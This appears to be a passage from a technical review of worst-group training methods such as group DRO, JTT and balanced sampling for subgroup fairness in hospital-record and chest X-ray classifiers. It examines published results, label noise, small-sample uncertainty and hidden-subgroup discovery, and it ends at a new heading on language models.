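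Results on two of the SubpopBench datasets, NICO++ and Living-17, show the limits of group weighting. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was 37.8%, compared with 37.6% for standard training. On Living-17, the figures were 27.2% and 28.2%, and none of the 21 methods that Jeong and colleagues compared exceeded 34%. Living-17 consists of broad classes of animals, and Zhu and colleagues explain that a class's training and test images can look noticeably different. The bear class, for example, includes sloth bears and polar bears. If the training data include few or no polar bears, giving more weight to the existing groups cannot teach the model what they look like.

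Better features and more relevant examples may help more. Zhu and colleagues used a version of Living-17 that adds 5% of the images in each test group to the training data. With the larger CLIP model, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.0%, and their robust method reached 85.0%. Average accuracy was about 98% for both, so worst-group accuracy was still more than 13 points below average.

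## Tests on hospital records and chest X-rays

In clinical data, the groups usually differ by sex, race or age, and researchers rarely know in advance why a model does worse for one of them. The model may rely on a misleading cue, as in the benchmarks, but a group may also have too few examples, less informative records or less accurate labels. Two large comparisons from 2022 found that worst-group training rarely helped under these conditions. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report narrower gaps with newer methods, but often don't make clear which groups benefited.

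### Predicting deaths, long stays and readmissions

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used five prediction tasks from three databases. Records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals supplied three of them: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. The other two tasks were to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III (from a Boston hospital) and 30,680 in eICU (from hospitals across the United States). The groups were defined by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. Pfohl and colleagues compared standard training on all patients with four alternatives:

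- a separate model for each group
- balanced sampling, which draws equally from every group
- worst-group selection of the stopping point and hyperparameters, by either loss or AUROC
- group DRO, in five forms

The five forms of group DRO differ in how they identify the worst-off group. One compares raw losses, two adjust the losses for group size in opposite directions, and one compares AUROC. The fifth subtracts the part of the loss that depends only on how common the outcome is, which can differ between groups. Among the Stanford patients, 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted the average risk for each patient's age group would have a loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. Group DRO based on raw losses would therefore give more weight to the older group even if the model ranked patients equally well in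 both.

With standard training, the AUROC for predicting death in the Stanford data was 0.827 overall, 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. (The published 95% interval for men, 0.77 to 0.86, is probably a misprint, because the test data should include about 630 deaths among men, which would give a much narrower interval.) By age, AUROC ranged from 0.73 in both the youngest and oldest groups to 0.89 at ages 30 to 45. By race and ethnicity, it was lowest for White patients, the largest group, at 0.80.

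Few alternatives improved on these results. The table lists the group-specific gains that Pfohl and colleagues report with intervals. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted risk and the estimated actual risk, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Method | Group that gained | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Black patients | Calibration error | −0.0035 | −0.0089 to −0.00048 |
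| Separate models | Ages 18–30 | Calibration error | −0.0030 | −0.0052 to −0.00058 |
| Separate models | Ages 30–45 | Calibration error | −0.0027 | −0.0044 to −0.0016 |
| Worst-group selection by AUROC | Women | AUROC | +0.0070 | 0.00019 to 0.015 |
| Worst-group selection by AUROC | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUROC | +0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.027 |
| Group DRO | Ages 75–90 | Calibration error | −0.0037 | −0.0057 to −0.00045 |

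Both gains in AUROC went to groups that already had relatively high scores. Women already had a higher AUROC than men, so the gap between the sexes probably widened slightly, and the "Other" category started at 0.84, among the highest of the racial and ethnic groups. Worst-group selection by AUROC also made calibration worse overall. The gain for Black patients is more useful, because balanced sampling roughly halved their calibration error from 0.0065. Chance could explain some of these results. With 13 groups and three measures, each method gets 39 comparisons on this task alone, and about one of them would show a significant gain even if the method had no effect.

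When the groups were defined by age, group DRO increased loss and calibration error and reduced AUROC, particularly for younger patients. The version that adjusts for outcome frequency worsened these results least. On the other four tasks, standard training was best overall, for the worst group and for each group, apart from some gains in overall calibration when predicting long stays. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that no approach helped consistently. They recommend improving results for a particular group by collecting data on more of its members or adding features that make the outcome easier to predict.

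The comparison may understate what group DRO can do. Pfohl and colleagues trained it with the network size, learning rate and dropout that had worked best for standard training, but on the image benchmarks group DRO needed much stronger regularization than standard training. They tuned its stopping point separately, which offers some protection against overfitting. They also caution that group DRO might help with smaller datasets, simpler models or more extreme imbalance between groups.

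### Balancing and equalized odds on chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, carried out a similar comparison on images. They used MIMIC-CXR, with 376,206 X-rays from Boston, and CheXpert, with 222,792 from Stanford. Separate classifiers detected a collapsed lung, a fracture, or "No Finding", meaning no abnormality at all. Besides standard training, they tested nine methods:

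| Aim | Methods |
|---|---|
| Simple changes to the data | Balanced training, separate models |
| Better results for the worst group | Group DRO, JTT, adversarially reweighted learning |
| Equalized odds | Four methods that penalize or constrain differences between groups |

Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second model to find which examples to weight more heavily, without using group labels. Equalized odds means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for every method by the highest worst-group AUROC on validation data, so differences in the selection rule cannot explain the results.

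No method did significantly better than balanced training on any measure. JTT and adversarially reweighted learning tended to give worse and more poorly calibrated models. Balanced training sometimes did better than standard training, especially in AUROC. But large gaps remained, and every model did much worse for older patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes earlier work in which gaps between the sexes also persisted after researchers balanced men and women in the training data.

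The equalized-odds methods closed gaps by lowering performance. Three of them add a penalty to the loss of balanced training. As Zhang and colleagues strengthened this penalty, the differences between groups in true and false positive rates shrank to zero, but AUROC fell sharply and calibration worsened. When a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too. Worst-group selection favored models with a weak penalty, so in the main comparison these methods left most of the gaps open.

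Which group appeared worse off also depended on the measure. With one threshold for everyone, the standard model for "No Finding" had higher recall but lower specificity for Black patients than for White patients, meaning that it more often declared sick Black patients healthy. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in AUROC or calibration, so training aimed at worst-group AUROC would have been unlikely to correct the problem.

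A more recent comparison on ChestX-ray14, another large X-ray collection, gave a similar result. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tested six strategies on 15 findings, including balanced sampling and methods that alter images to hide a patient's sex or age. The strategies did not differ significantly in how much AUROC varied between groups (p = 0.32). The best image-altering method had about the same worst-group AUROC as balanced sampling and training on the original data.

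### Gaps measured against faulty labels

All these comparisons depend on the test labels being correct. In MIMIC-CXR, a program assigned the labels by applying hand-written rules to radiologists' reports. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that the program had labeled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and one of three racial or ethnic categories. The radiologist, who saw only the text, agreed with 64.1% of the labels. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40. The classifiers' results followed the same pattern.

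Faulty labels can create a gap in measured accuracy where none exists. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of patients in each of two age groups, but the labels are wrong for 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. If the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, it agrees with the labels for 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of the younger group and 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% of the older group, a measured gap of 12 points. Group DRO would then give more weight to the older group, whose labels are worse. Faulty labels can also hide a real gap, because a classifier that learns to copy systematic label errors will look accurate for a group that it serves badly.

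The check does not prove that the program was worse at reading older patients' reports. Suppose it recognizes every normal report but also labels 20% of abnormal ones as "No Finding". If half of the younger patients are healthy, 83% of their "No Finding" labels will be correct. If only 10% of the older patients are healthy, the figure falls to 36%, even though the program treats both groups identically. In MIMIC-CXR, "No Finding" is less common among patients over 80 (23%) than among those aged 18 to 40 (63%). Either way, a "No Finding" label is less likely to be correct for an older patient.

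Zhang and colleagues also compared predictions with outcomes that do not depend on reading a report, such as death in hospital. Calibration against the original labels did not differ significantly between groups, but patients in the "Other" ethnic category had higher mortality than other patients with the same predicted chance of "No Finding". Although death is only an indirect sign of an abnormal X-ray, the result shows that equal calibration against the labels does not guarantee equal calibration against patient outcomes.

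In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) argue that label noise is probably not a major cause of gaps on CheXpert. Eight radiologists disagreed with the majority diagnosis about equally often for men (9.3%) and women (9.6%), and for White (9.6%) and Asian (8.7%) patients. However, none of the 327 patients in this analysis were Black. Disagreement among radiologists about images is also weak evidence about the errors a program makes when it extracts labels from their reports.

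Training a model on biased labels can also widen a true gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline structures in medical images. When the researchers trained a model on biased labels, the gap between age groups grew by 66%, even though they had balanced the training data by age.

### Why the benchmark gains do not carry over

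Worst-group training works best when standard training makes large, avoidable errors. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), the AUROC of standard models fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on test data where a misleading cue no longer matched the label. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), group DRO usually improved models biased by such cues, even with only about 800 training images. In the hospital records, by contrast, no single known cue explains why predictions are less accurate for men.

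Standard training is also less likely to leave avoidable errors on the clinical groups, because these groups are large enough for such errors to raise the average loss noticeably. Men are 43% of the Stanford patients, whereas blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA training images. Black patients are only 3.9% of the Stanford data, but there are still 8,189 of them.

Clinical models also often have information about a patient's group. Pfohl and colleagues included sex, race and age among the inputs for the Stanford tasks. X-ray models can largely infer these attributes. Mottez and colleagues predicted sex from a network's features with an AUROC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. With enough data, a flexible model can then reach the lowest achievable error for each group without group weights. On Waterbirds, the background is just as visible, but 56 waterbirds on land are too few for a large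 network to learn this exception reliably.

Studies also measure success differently. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 74.5%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 78.9%. The gap between them shrank from 46.9 points to 4.4. A change in the balance between missed diagnoses and false alarms could produce most of this effect, so the apparent contradiction with the results of Zhang and colleagues may not be real.

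Suppose 10% of patients are sick, and a classifier detects 40% of them and clears 95% of the healthy. Its average accuracy is 89.5%. With a lower threshold, the same scores might detect 75% of the sick and clear 79% of the healthy, for an average of 78.6%. If groups are defined by diagnosis and a demographic attribute, much as the four standard benchmarks define them by label and cue, the worst group is likely to consist of sick patients. The lower threshold would raise that group's accuracy by 35 points without changing AUROC. This change may be worthwhile if missed diagnoses are especially harmful, but a hospital could achieve it by lowering the threshold, without worst-group training.

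Some clinical models have almost no gap to close. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 62,285 cases from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital. AUROC was 0.690 for men and 0.689 for women, and ranged from 0.683 to 0.694 by race and ethnicity. However, the model was not especially accurate for any group, and at the chosen threshold it missed 37% to 41% of readmissions in each racial and ethnic group.

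### Newer methods that narrow gaps

Some newer methods do report smaller gaps. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, add a penalty to standard training that works as follows:

1. In each small batch of images, find the group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted probability of disease. These patients are at risk of a missed diagnosis.
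2. Find the group whose healthy patients have the highest average predicted probability. These patients are at risk of a false alarm.
3. Penalize the model if the lowest-scoring sick patients in the first group do not score above all the healthy patients in the batch.
4. Penalize it if the highest-scoring healthy patients in the second group do not score below all the sick patients.

The search covers sex, race and age together, so the worst-off group can be defined by sex in one batch and by race in the next. To reduce this penalty, the model has to separate sick from healthy patients better. Adding errors to a well-served group therefore brings no benefit, whereas the penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested reward a model merely for making groups similar.

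Kurian and colleagues measure the disparity between groups as

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. They averaged this over sex, race and age for two datasets: 82,282 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with at least one of three conditions, and 3,300 retinal scans of people with and without glaucoma.

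| Training | X-ray disparity | Change in AUROC | Retinal disparity | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.254 | – | 0.354 | – |
| FairBatch | 0.195 | −0.009 | 0.330 | −0.028 |
| Group DRO | 0.163 | −0.008 | 0.323 | −0.011 |
| JTT | 0.156 | −0.015 | 0.273 | −0.061 |
| Kurian and colleagues' penalty | 0.127 | −0.007 | 0.226 | −0.006 |

The new penalty halved the disparity on X-rays with little loss of AUROC. Group DRO and JTT also reduced the disparity, which fits the idea that these methods change decisions at a given threshold more than they improve the ranking of patients. The penalty's advantage over group DRO is less certain. By race, for example, the X-ray disparity was 0.174 (standard error 0.042) with the penalty and 0.226 (standard error 0.035) with group DRO.

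The comparison does not include plain balanced training, which no method had beaten in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. FairBatch is related, but it keeps adjusting the mix of groups during training. The disparity measure also cannot show whether a gap narrowed because one group improved or because another got worse. If two groups have true positive rates of 80% and 64% and false positive rates of 20% and 10%, the disparity is 0.35. It falls to zero if both groups end up at 64% and 20%, even though the first group then has more missed diagnoses and the second has more false alarms. The results therefore show that gaps narrowed, but not that the worst group did better or that no group did worse.

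Another approach is to generate artificial images of underrepresented patients. In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on rebalanced data and on physicians' judgments about which images show a disease correctly. They then trained a classifier on both real and generated images. On chest X-rays, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men, and FairGen raised the AUROC for men to 0.74. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gap mainly to this gain rather than to a loss for women.

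However, Li and colleagues compared FairGen only with an ordinary classifier and other image generators, not with group DRO or JTT, so the baselines are weak for judging worst-group training. The gain for men is relative to a classifier that used images from unmodified Stable Diffusion, and it is reported without a confidence interval. The images may not account for the whole gain, because FairGen also gives more weight to groups with lower validation accuracy when it trains the classifier. This weighting is mild, though: with accuracies of 71% and 76%, the weights would be about 1.03 and 0.97. FairGen was also not best on every measure. Its gap in equal opportunity on chest X-rays was 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary classifier and 0.37 for a generator trained with a simpler form of resampling.

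Mottez and colleagues kept an X-ray network's features and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. This reduced gaps by sex, age and race on CheXpert while maintaining or improving overall performance. It did about as well as or better than other methods, including retraining the whole network with weighted sampling. The gaps were smallest when they also chose training images by active learning, which favors images the model is uncertain about.

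The gaps by race that Mottez and colleagues report are hard to interpret because their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common a disease is. In their data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients have enlarged hearts, so a classifier that guesses at random would score about 0.18 for Black patients and 0.12 for White patients. The researchers also chose hyperparameters by a score that subtracts the gaps from overall performance, which may account for part of the narrowing.

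They give one example with error rates for each group, the share of women with fluid around the lungs whom the model missed:

| | White women | Asian women | Black women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.9% | 13.6% | 15.4% | 2.3 points |
| After | 14.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% | 1.0 point |

The worst-off group improved and the gap narrowed, but Asian women did slightly worse. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to tell whether a change of 0.3 points is more than chance.

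Methods designed to reduce subgroup gaps in classifiers may not work on other parts of a clinical system. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, studied models that turn noisy scans into clearer images before a second model makes the diagnosis. They fine-tuned the first model with balanced sampling or an equalized-odds penalty, but neither did much to reduce gaps between subgroups in the diagnoses.

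### Small groups and uncertain results

The precision of a group's AUROC depends largely on how many of its members have the outcome. The table uses the Stanford mortality data. Its death counts are estimates based on each group's death rate and the quarter of patients set aside for testing.

| Group | Patients | Deaths in test data | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8,189 | about 40 | 0.82 | 0.77–0.87 |
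| White | 111,452 | about 560 | 0.80 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Ages 18–30 | 24,638 | about 40 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.80 |
| Ages 75–90 | 35,206 | about 360 | 0.73 | 0.70–0.75 |

The interval for Black patients is more than three times as wide as the one for White patients. So few patients in the youngest group died that its AUROC could be anywhere from poor to fairly good, even though the group is not small. Comparing two methods on the same patients gives narrower intervals, because both are tested on the same easy and difficult cases. Even so, Pfohl and colleagues warn that their study may have been unable to detect some differences in small groups. Finding no significant improvement is therefore weaker evidence that a method doesn't help in a group with 40 deaths than in one with 560.

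Wohlrapp and colleagues tested how three image reconstruction methods changed gaps between subgroups for 12 diseases. They found eight significant changes by sex, 12 by age and none by race. They attribute the lack of significant changes by race to large error bars. Some became significant when they excluded the smallest racial groups.

Small samples can also produce extreme gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a 100-point difference in underdiagnosis between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for one X-ray finding, a breathing tube in the neck, but the dataset had only 163 such cases across all ages. Training for the worst group could end up optimizing for gaps like this one.

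Collecting more data, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend, may not help if the new patients come from a different hospital. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 eICU hospitals, then added up to 1,000 from another. Increasing a racial group's share of the training data, adding more of its members, or choosing a hospital with similar patients did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for patients in the "Other" category.

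These results are also noisy. One of the hospitals had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test sample of 400 would include about seven. One changed prediction would then move their accuracy by about 15 points. Averaged across hospitals, the best choice of added data raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Chance alone could produce a similar spread. In a further test on MIMIC-IV, accuracy for Black patients in one admission category fell by 4.2 points, but the category included only 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one patient's prediction.

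Tan and colleagues found that added data tended to improve a group's accuracy when it brought the share of the group predicted to have the outcome closer to the share that actually had it. This relationship is partly arithmetic. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Using the relationship to choose data requires enough patients with known outcomes to estimate the group's true rate.

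Statistical methods that use unlabeled images can make estimates of subgroup gaps more precise without new diagnoses. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audited a CheXpert classifier using 500 X-rays labeled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabeled ones. Including the unlabeled images reduced the variance of the estimated gap in true positive rates between men and women by 60.9%. This makes the confidence interval about 37% narrower, as much as having 2.56 times as many labeled images would. The estimate from both sets of images suggested that there was a gap.

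## Experiments that change which groups the training uses

Worst-group training protects only the groups that researchers define. The clinical comparisons grouped patients by sex, race or age, which hospitals routinely record. But a model can do equally well for two such groups and still do badly for some of the people in each. In this invented example, each cell gives the accuracy and the number of patients.

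| | Under 60 | 60 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95% (400) | 70% (100) | 90% (500) |
| Women | 70% (100) | 95% (400) | 90% (500) |
| Both sexes | 90% (500) | 90% (500) | 90% (1,000) |

Accuracy is 25 points lower for older men and younger women than for younger men and older women, although there is no gap by sex or age alone. Balancing the sexes would change nothing, because they are already equal in number. If the losses follow the same pattern as the accuracies, group DRO with men and women as the groups would also keep its weights equal.

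Leaving a group out of group DRO can even harm that group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to train without known groups in *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation*. The later version of their paper, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, includes a proof that, for at least one group, omitting it means some group DRO solution has a higher loss on that group than standard training does, unless standard training does just as well as group DRO on the worst of the remaining groups.

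Suppose there are two groups, and group DRO is applied only to group A and brings A's loss below its level under standard training. Group B's loss must then rise, because otherwise the average loss would fall too, and standard training already gives the lowest possible average. With more than two groups, the theorem does not imply that every omitted group's loss rises.

### Balancing the wrong attribute

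In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues trained models on the same data with many different definitions of the groups. One of their four datasets has 3,225 chest X-rays from CheXpert. The task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading cue is a pacemaker. In the training data, the cue matches the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, and each combination of sex and diagnosis makes up a quarter of the images. In the test data, all eight combinations of sex, diagnosis and pacemaker are equally common, so pacemakers are unrelated to the diagnosis.

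With standard training, accuracy was 89.8% on validation images that contained the same misleading link, but only 65.9% on the test images. On the validation images, the accuracy gap was 11.6 points between the sexes and only 5.8 points between patients with and without pacemakers, so a researcher would probably have chosen the wrong groups and trained for the worse-off sex. On the test images, the gap was 5.2 points between the sexes and 22.0 points between the pacemaker groups.

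Alloula and colleagues compared four methods: group DRO, resampling the groups to equal size, training a separate classifier for each group, and making the model's internal features more similar across groups. The table gives results for the first two, averaged over both methods and all four datasets. Each dataset has a second attribute besides the cue, such as sex in the X-rays or smiling in CelebA, and both result columns compare the two groups it defines.

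| Groups used in training | Accuracy of the worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Cue | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Cue, label and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training on combinations of cue and label raised the accuracy of the second attribute's worse-off group by 7.4 points and halved the gap between its two groups, while training on the second attribute itself did not help the worse-off group. The better-off group also gained, from 76.9% to 81.1%, so on average this remedy achieved all three outcomes for the second attribute. The slight harm from the unhelpful groupings is within the variation between runs, about 2 points for accuracy and 3 to 4 for the gap.

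The separate classifiers showed a similar pattern. On the X-rays, dividing patients by whether they had a pacemaker raised AUROC by 0.07. Separate classifiers work better with groups defined by the cue alone, because a classifier trained on a group with only one diagnosis couldn't learn to tell diagnoses apart.

Group DRO and resampling performed worse when more than 10% of the cue-and-label group assignments were wrong, but they still did better than standard training. Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference.

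### Why another set of groups can work better

Group weights change how much each group counts in training, but not the mix of people within it. However the two sexes are weighted in the X-ray training data, the cue will still match the diagnosis for at least 80% of the weighted total, so the model will still benefit from relying on it. If one sex is hurt more than the other because of this reliance, weighting the sexes cannot remove the cause.

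When groups are defined by pacemaker and diagnosis, weighting them equally reduces the overall rate at which pacemaker status matches the diagnosis to 50%, the same as in the test data. But some of the link remains within each sex, with a match for 73% of one sex and 36% of the other. The first sex also has only 37% of the total weight. Balancing all eight combinations of pacemaker, diagnosis and sex removes these distortions too, which may explain why it did best.

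Alloula and colleagues measure how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test data. If $w_i$ is the share of the training weight on combination $i$, their reported values correspond to

$$D = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \ln\frac{1/8}{w_i},$$

a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. (The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but this order reproduces its numbers.) The lowest attainable $D$ is 0.527 with groups defined by sex, the same as with no weighting, 0.113 with cue and label, and 0 with all eight combinations. A standard inequality then limits the test error to the training error plus $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 51, 24 and 0 percentage points respectively.

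Groupings with lower divergence tended to have higher test AUROC, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But most groupings have a divergence close to either 0.113 or 0.527, so the correlations mainly reflect the fact that groupings with both cue and label did better than the others.

JTT's results fit this account less well. JTT uses groups only for model selection. On the X-rays, selecting by sex and selecting by cue and label both gave an AUROC of 0.791. Selecting by all eight combinations gave 0.682, below the 0.740 of standard training. Some of these combinations make up just over 1% of the data, so their validation results are probably too noisy for choosing a model.

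The design also favors the conclusion. The sexes were equal in number from the start, so balancing them could not have had any effect, and the researchers knew the cue and the test distribution. They did not study groups that differ in error floor or label quality. They advise investigating the cause of a gap before choosing the training groups, while still evaluating the model on the groups that matter.

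Two related papers question whether training data should be balanced across groups. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that a group's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others. It predicts which case applies from how separate the groups are in the model's internal features. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) calculates which change in the mix of groups would help most and finds that this change can move the mix away from full balance.

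### Searching for hidden groups

When nobody knows the cause of a gap, an algorithm can search for groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this for a network that detects enlarged hearts on 223,228 chest X-rays. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe each image by the features that the image-text model CLIP extracts from it.
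2. Combine these features with the network's own predictions.
3. Sort the validation images into 15 clusters of similar images.
4. Assign each test image to a cluster and compare the network's results for that cluster with those for all other images.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters and from about 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and other diagnoses. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the network detected, ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters and from 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. Many clusters corresponded to the type of image, such as a side view, or to medical devices, while others had no clear explanation. Demographic attributes were less important. Two clusters with similar recorded attributes differed by 6 points in accuracy.

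Part of the wider range comes from the clustering method. Clustering partly on predictions tends to group images with positive predictions, and such a cluster must have high sensitivity and low specificity. The cluster with the lowest accuracy had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, so the network called almost every image in it positive. Its AUROC was also low, at 0.67, but AUROC is usually lower when the scores span a narrow range. A hospital could use this cluster to identify patients whose positive results are unreliable, but the cluster is not evidence that a particular kind of patient gets worse predictions.

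Bissoto and colleagues tested whether a discovered group can help reduce a gap. They chose the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy (76%), in which pacemakers were common, and trained with group DRO on two groups, this cluster and everyone else. Balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) for patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

This suggests that the worse-off patients can benefit even if nobody labels pacemakers for training. But the evidence is weak. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the standard error of each figure is roughly 3 points, and the study gives no confidence interval for the change. It also doesn't report results for other patients after the retraining, so we don't know whether the gap narrowed or whether anyone else did worse.

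### Training on appearance or on errors

In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested discovered groups more broadly. They sorted skin photographs and mammograms into clusters by appearance, then applied existing fairness methods to these clusters instead of demographic groups. They evaluated every model on demographic groups, including combinations of sex and age.

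The best method, FairDi, trains expert models for separate groups and combines their knowledge in one model. When training used clusters instead of demographic groups, its worst-group AUROC rose from 0.851 to 0.869 and the gap between groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067. FIS, which reweights group losses and is therefore closer to group DRO, improved less. Its worst-group AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.827 and its gap fell from 0.102 to 0.097. For one method, FaMI, the gap grew from 0.095 to 0.106. These figures are averages over seven ways of grouping patients, five of them on the same skin dataset.

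Masroor and colleagues explain the benefit with a theorem. If a demographic group consists entirely of whole clusters, its average loss is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the loss of the worst cluster. Lowering the worst cluster's loss therefore lowers the upper limit on the loss of every such group. But in their skin data, each cluster contains both men and women, so the theorem does not apply to either sex. A cluster's average loss of 0.3 could combine a loss of 0.1 for men and 0.5 for women. The theorem also does not limit the gap between groups, since two groups can both be below the upper limit and still differ. The experimental gains therefore need another explanation.

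Another option is to work directly from the model's errors instead of using groups. Gourabathina and colleagues' method, LEIA (low-rank error-informed adaptation, later renamed MARLA), starts with a network trained in the standard way. It gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct class has a low predicted probability, as automatic feature reweighting does, but without adjusting for class size. LEIA then finds the few directions in which the features of the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the class scores that can use only those directions.

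The restriction seems to improve worst-group accuracy. On CheXpert, the restricted version reached 75.3%, while a version that could change the whole last layer reached 56.4%. The results in the table were obtained without any group labels, even for model selection, which used worst-class accuracy. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, LEIA | Gap, standard | Gap, LEIA |
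|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 15.0 points | 3.6 points |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 37.4 points | 12.4 points |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | 14.6 points | 11.5 points |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.3% | 46.9 points | 4.3 points |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 78.2% | 7.9 points | 2.8 points |

The worst group improved and the gap narrowed in every row. On CheXpert, average accuracy fell by 9 points, so some patients did worse. Retraining the classifier with balanced classes gave almost the same worst-group accuracy there (74.6%), so finding hidden groups may have contributed little.

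*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* also tests group DRO when researchers know only some of the groups. On CheXpert, it reached a worst-group accuracy of about 70% when it used only race or only sex, compared with 74.5% when it used all the groups. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and both results are far above standard training's 41.7%. Training with an incomplete set of groups can still help the omitted ones, probably when the same fault in the model affects them all.

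LEIA treats a low probability for an example's label as a sign of avoidable error, so wrong labels can distort its weighting. If a healthy patient's X-ray is labeled as diseased, a good model will give that label a low probability, and LEIA will give the image extra weight. Like last-layer retraining, LEIA also cannot recover information that the network's features lack.

### Chance findings among many groups

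The more groups a search covers, the larger the gaps that will appear by chance. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients of every kind, and a researcher tests it on 100 groups of 50 patients. The worst group will typically score about 65% and the best about 93%, a 28-point gap due entirely to chance.

The worst group, which scored 65%, would be expected to score 80% on new patients even if the model did not change. If the researcher retrained the model for that group before testing it on the new patients, and compared only the group's old and new scores, the training would seem to have added 15 points. A fair test compares the old and new models on the new patients.

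Bissoto and colleagues formed the clusters on validation images and measured the gaps on separate test images. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For 15 clusters and four measures, this would require a p-value below about 0.0008. Accuracy still differed significantly between the cluster and other patients for 11 of the 15 clusters, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these gaps.

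Their retraining experiment was less protected against a chance result. They chose the cluster because of its poor results on the test images, and they used the same 200 pacemaker labels both to link it to pacemakers and to measure the improvement. Confirming the 3.2-point gain would require testing on other patients.

New data from the same source can rule out chance as the cause of a gap between subgroups, but not bias in how patients entered the dataset. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that comparisons between subgroups may be invalid under such selection bias unless researchers make explicit assumptions about it. For example, a hospital might X-ray young patients only when they are severely ill. A model may then look more accurate for young patients than it would be in a clinic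 that also sees mild cases, and a second sample from the same hospital would show the same misleading gap.

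## Worst-group training of language models

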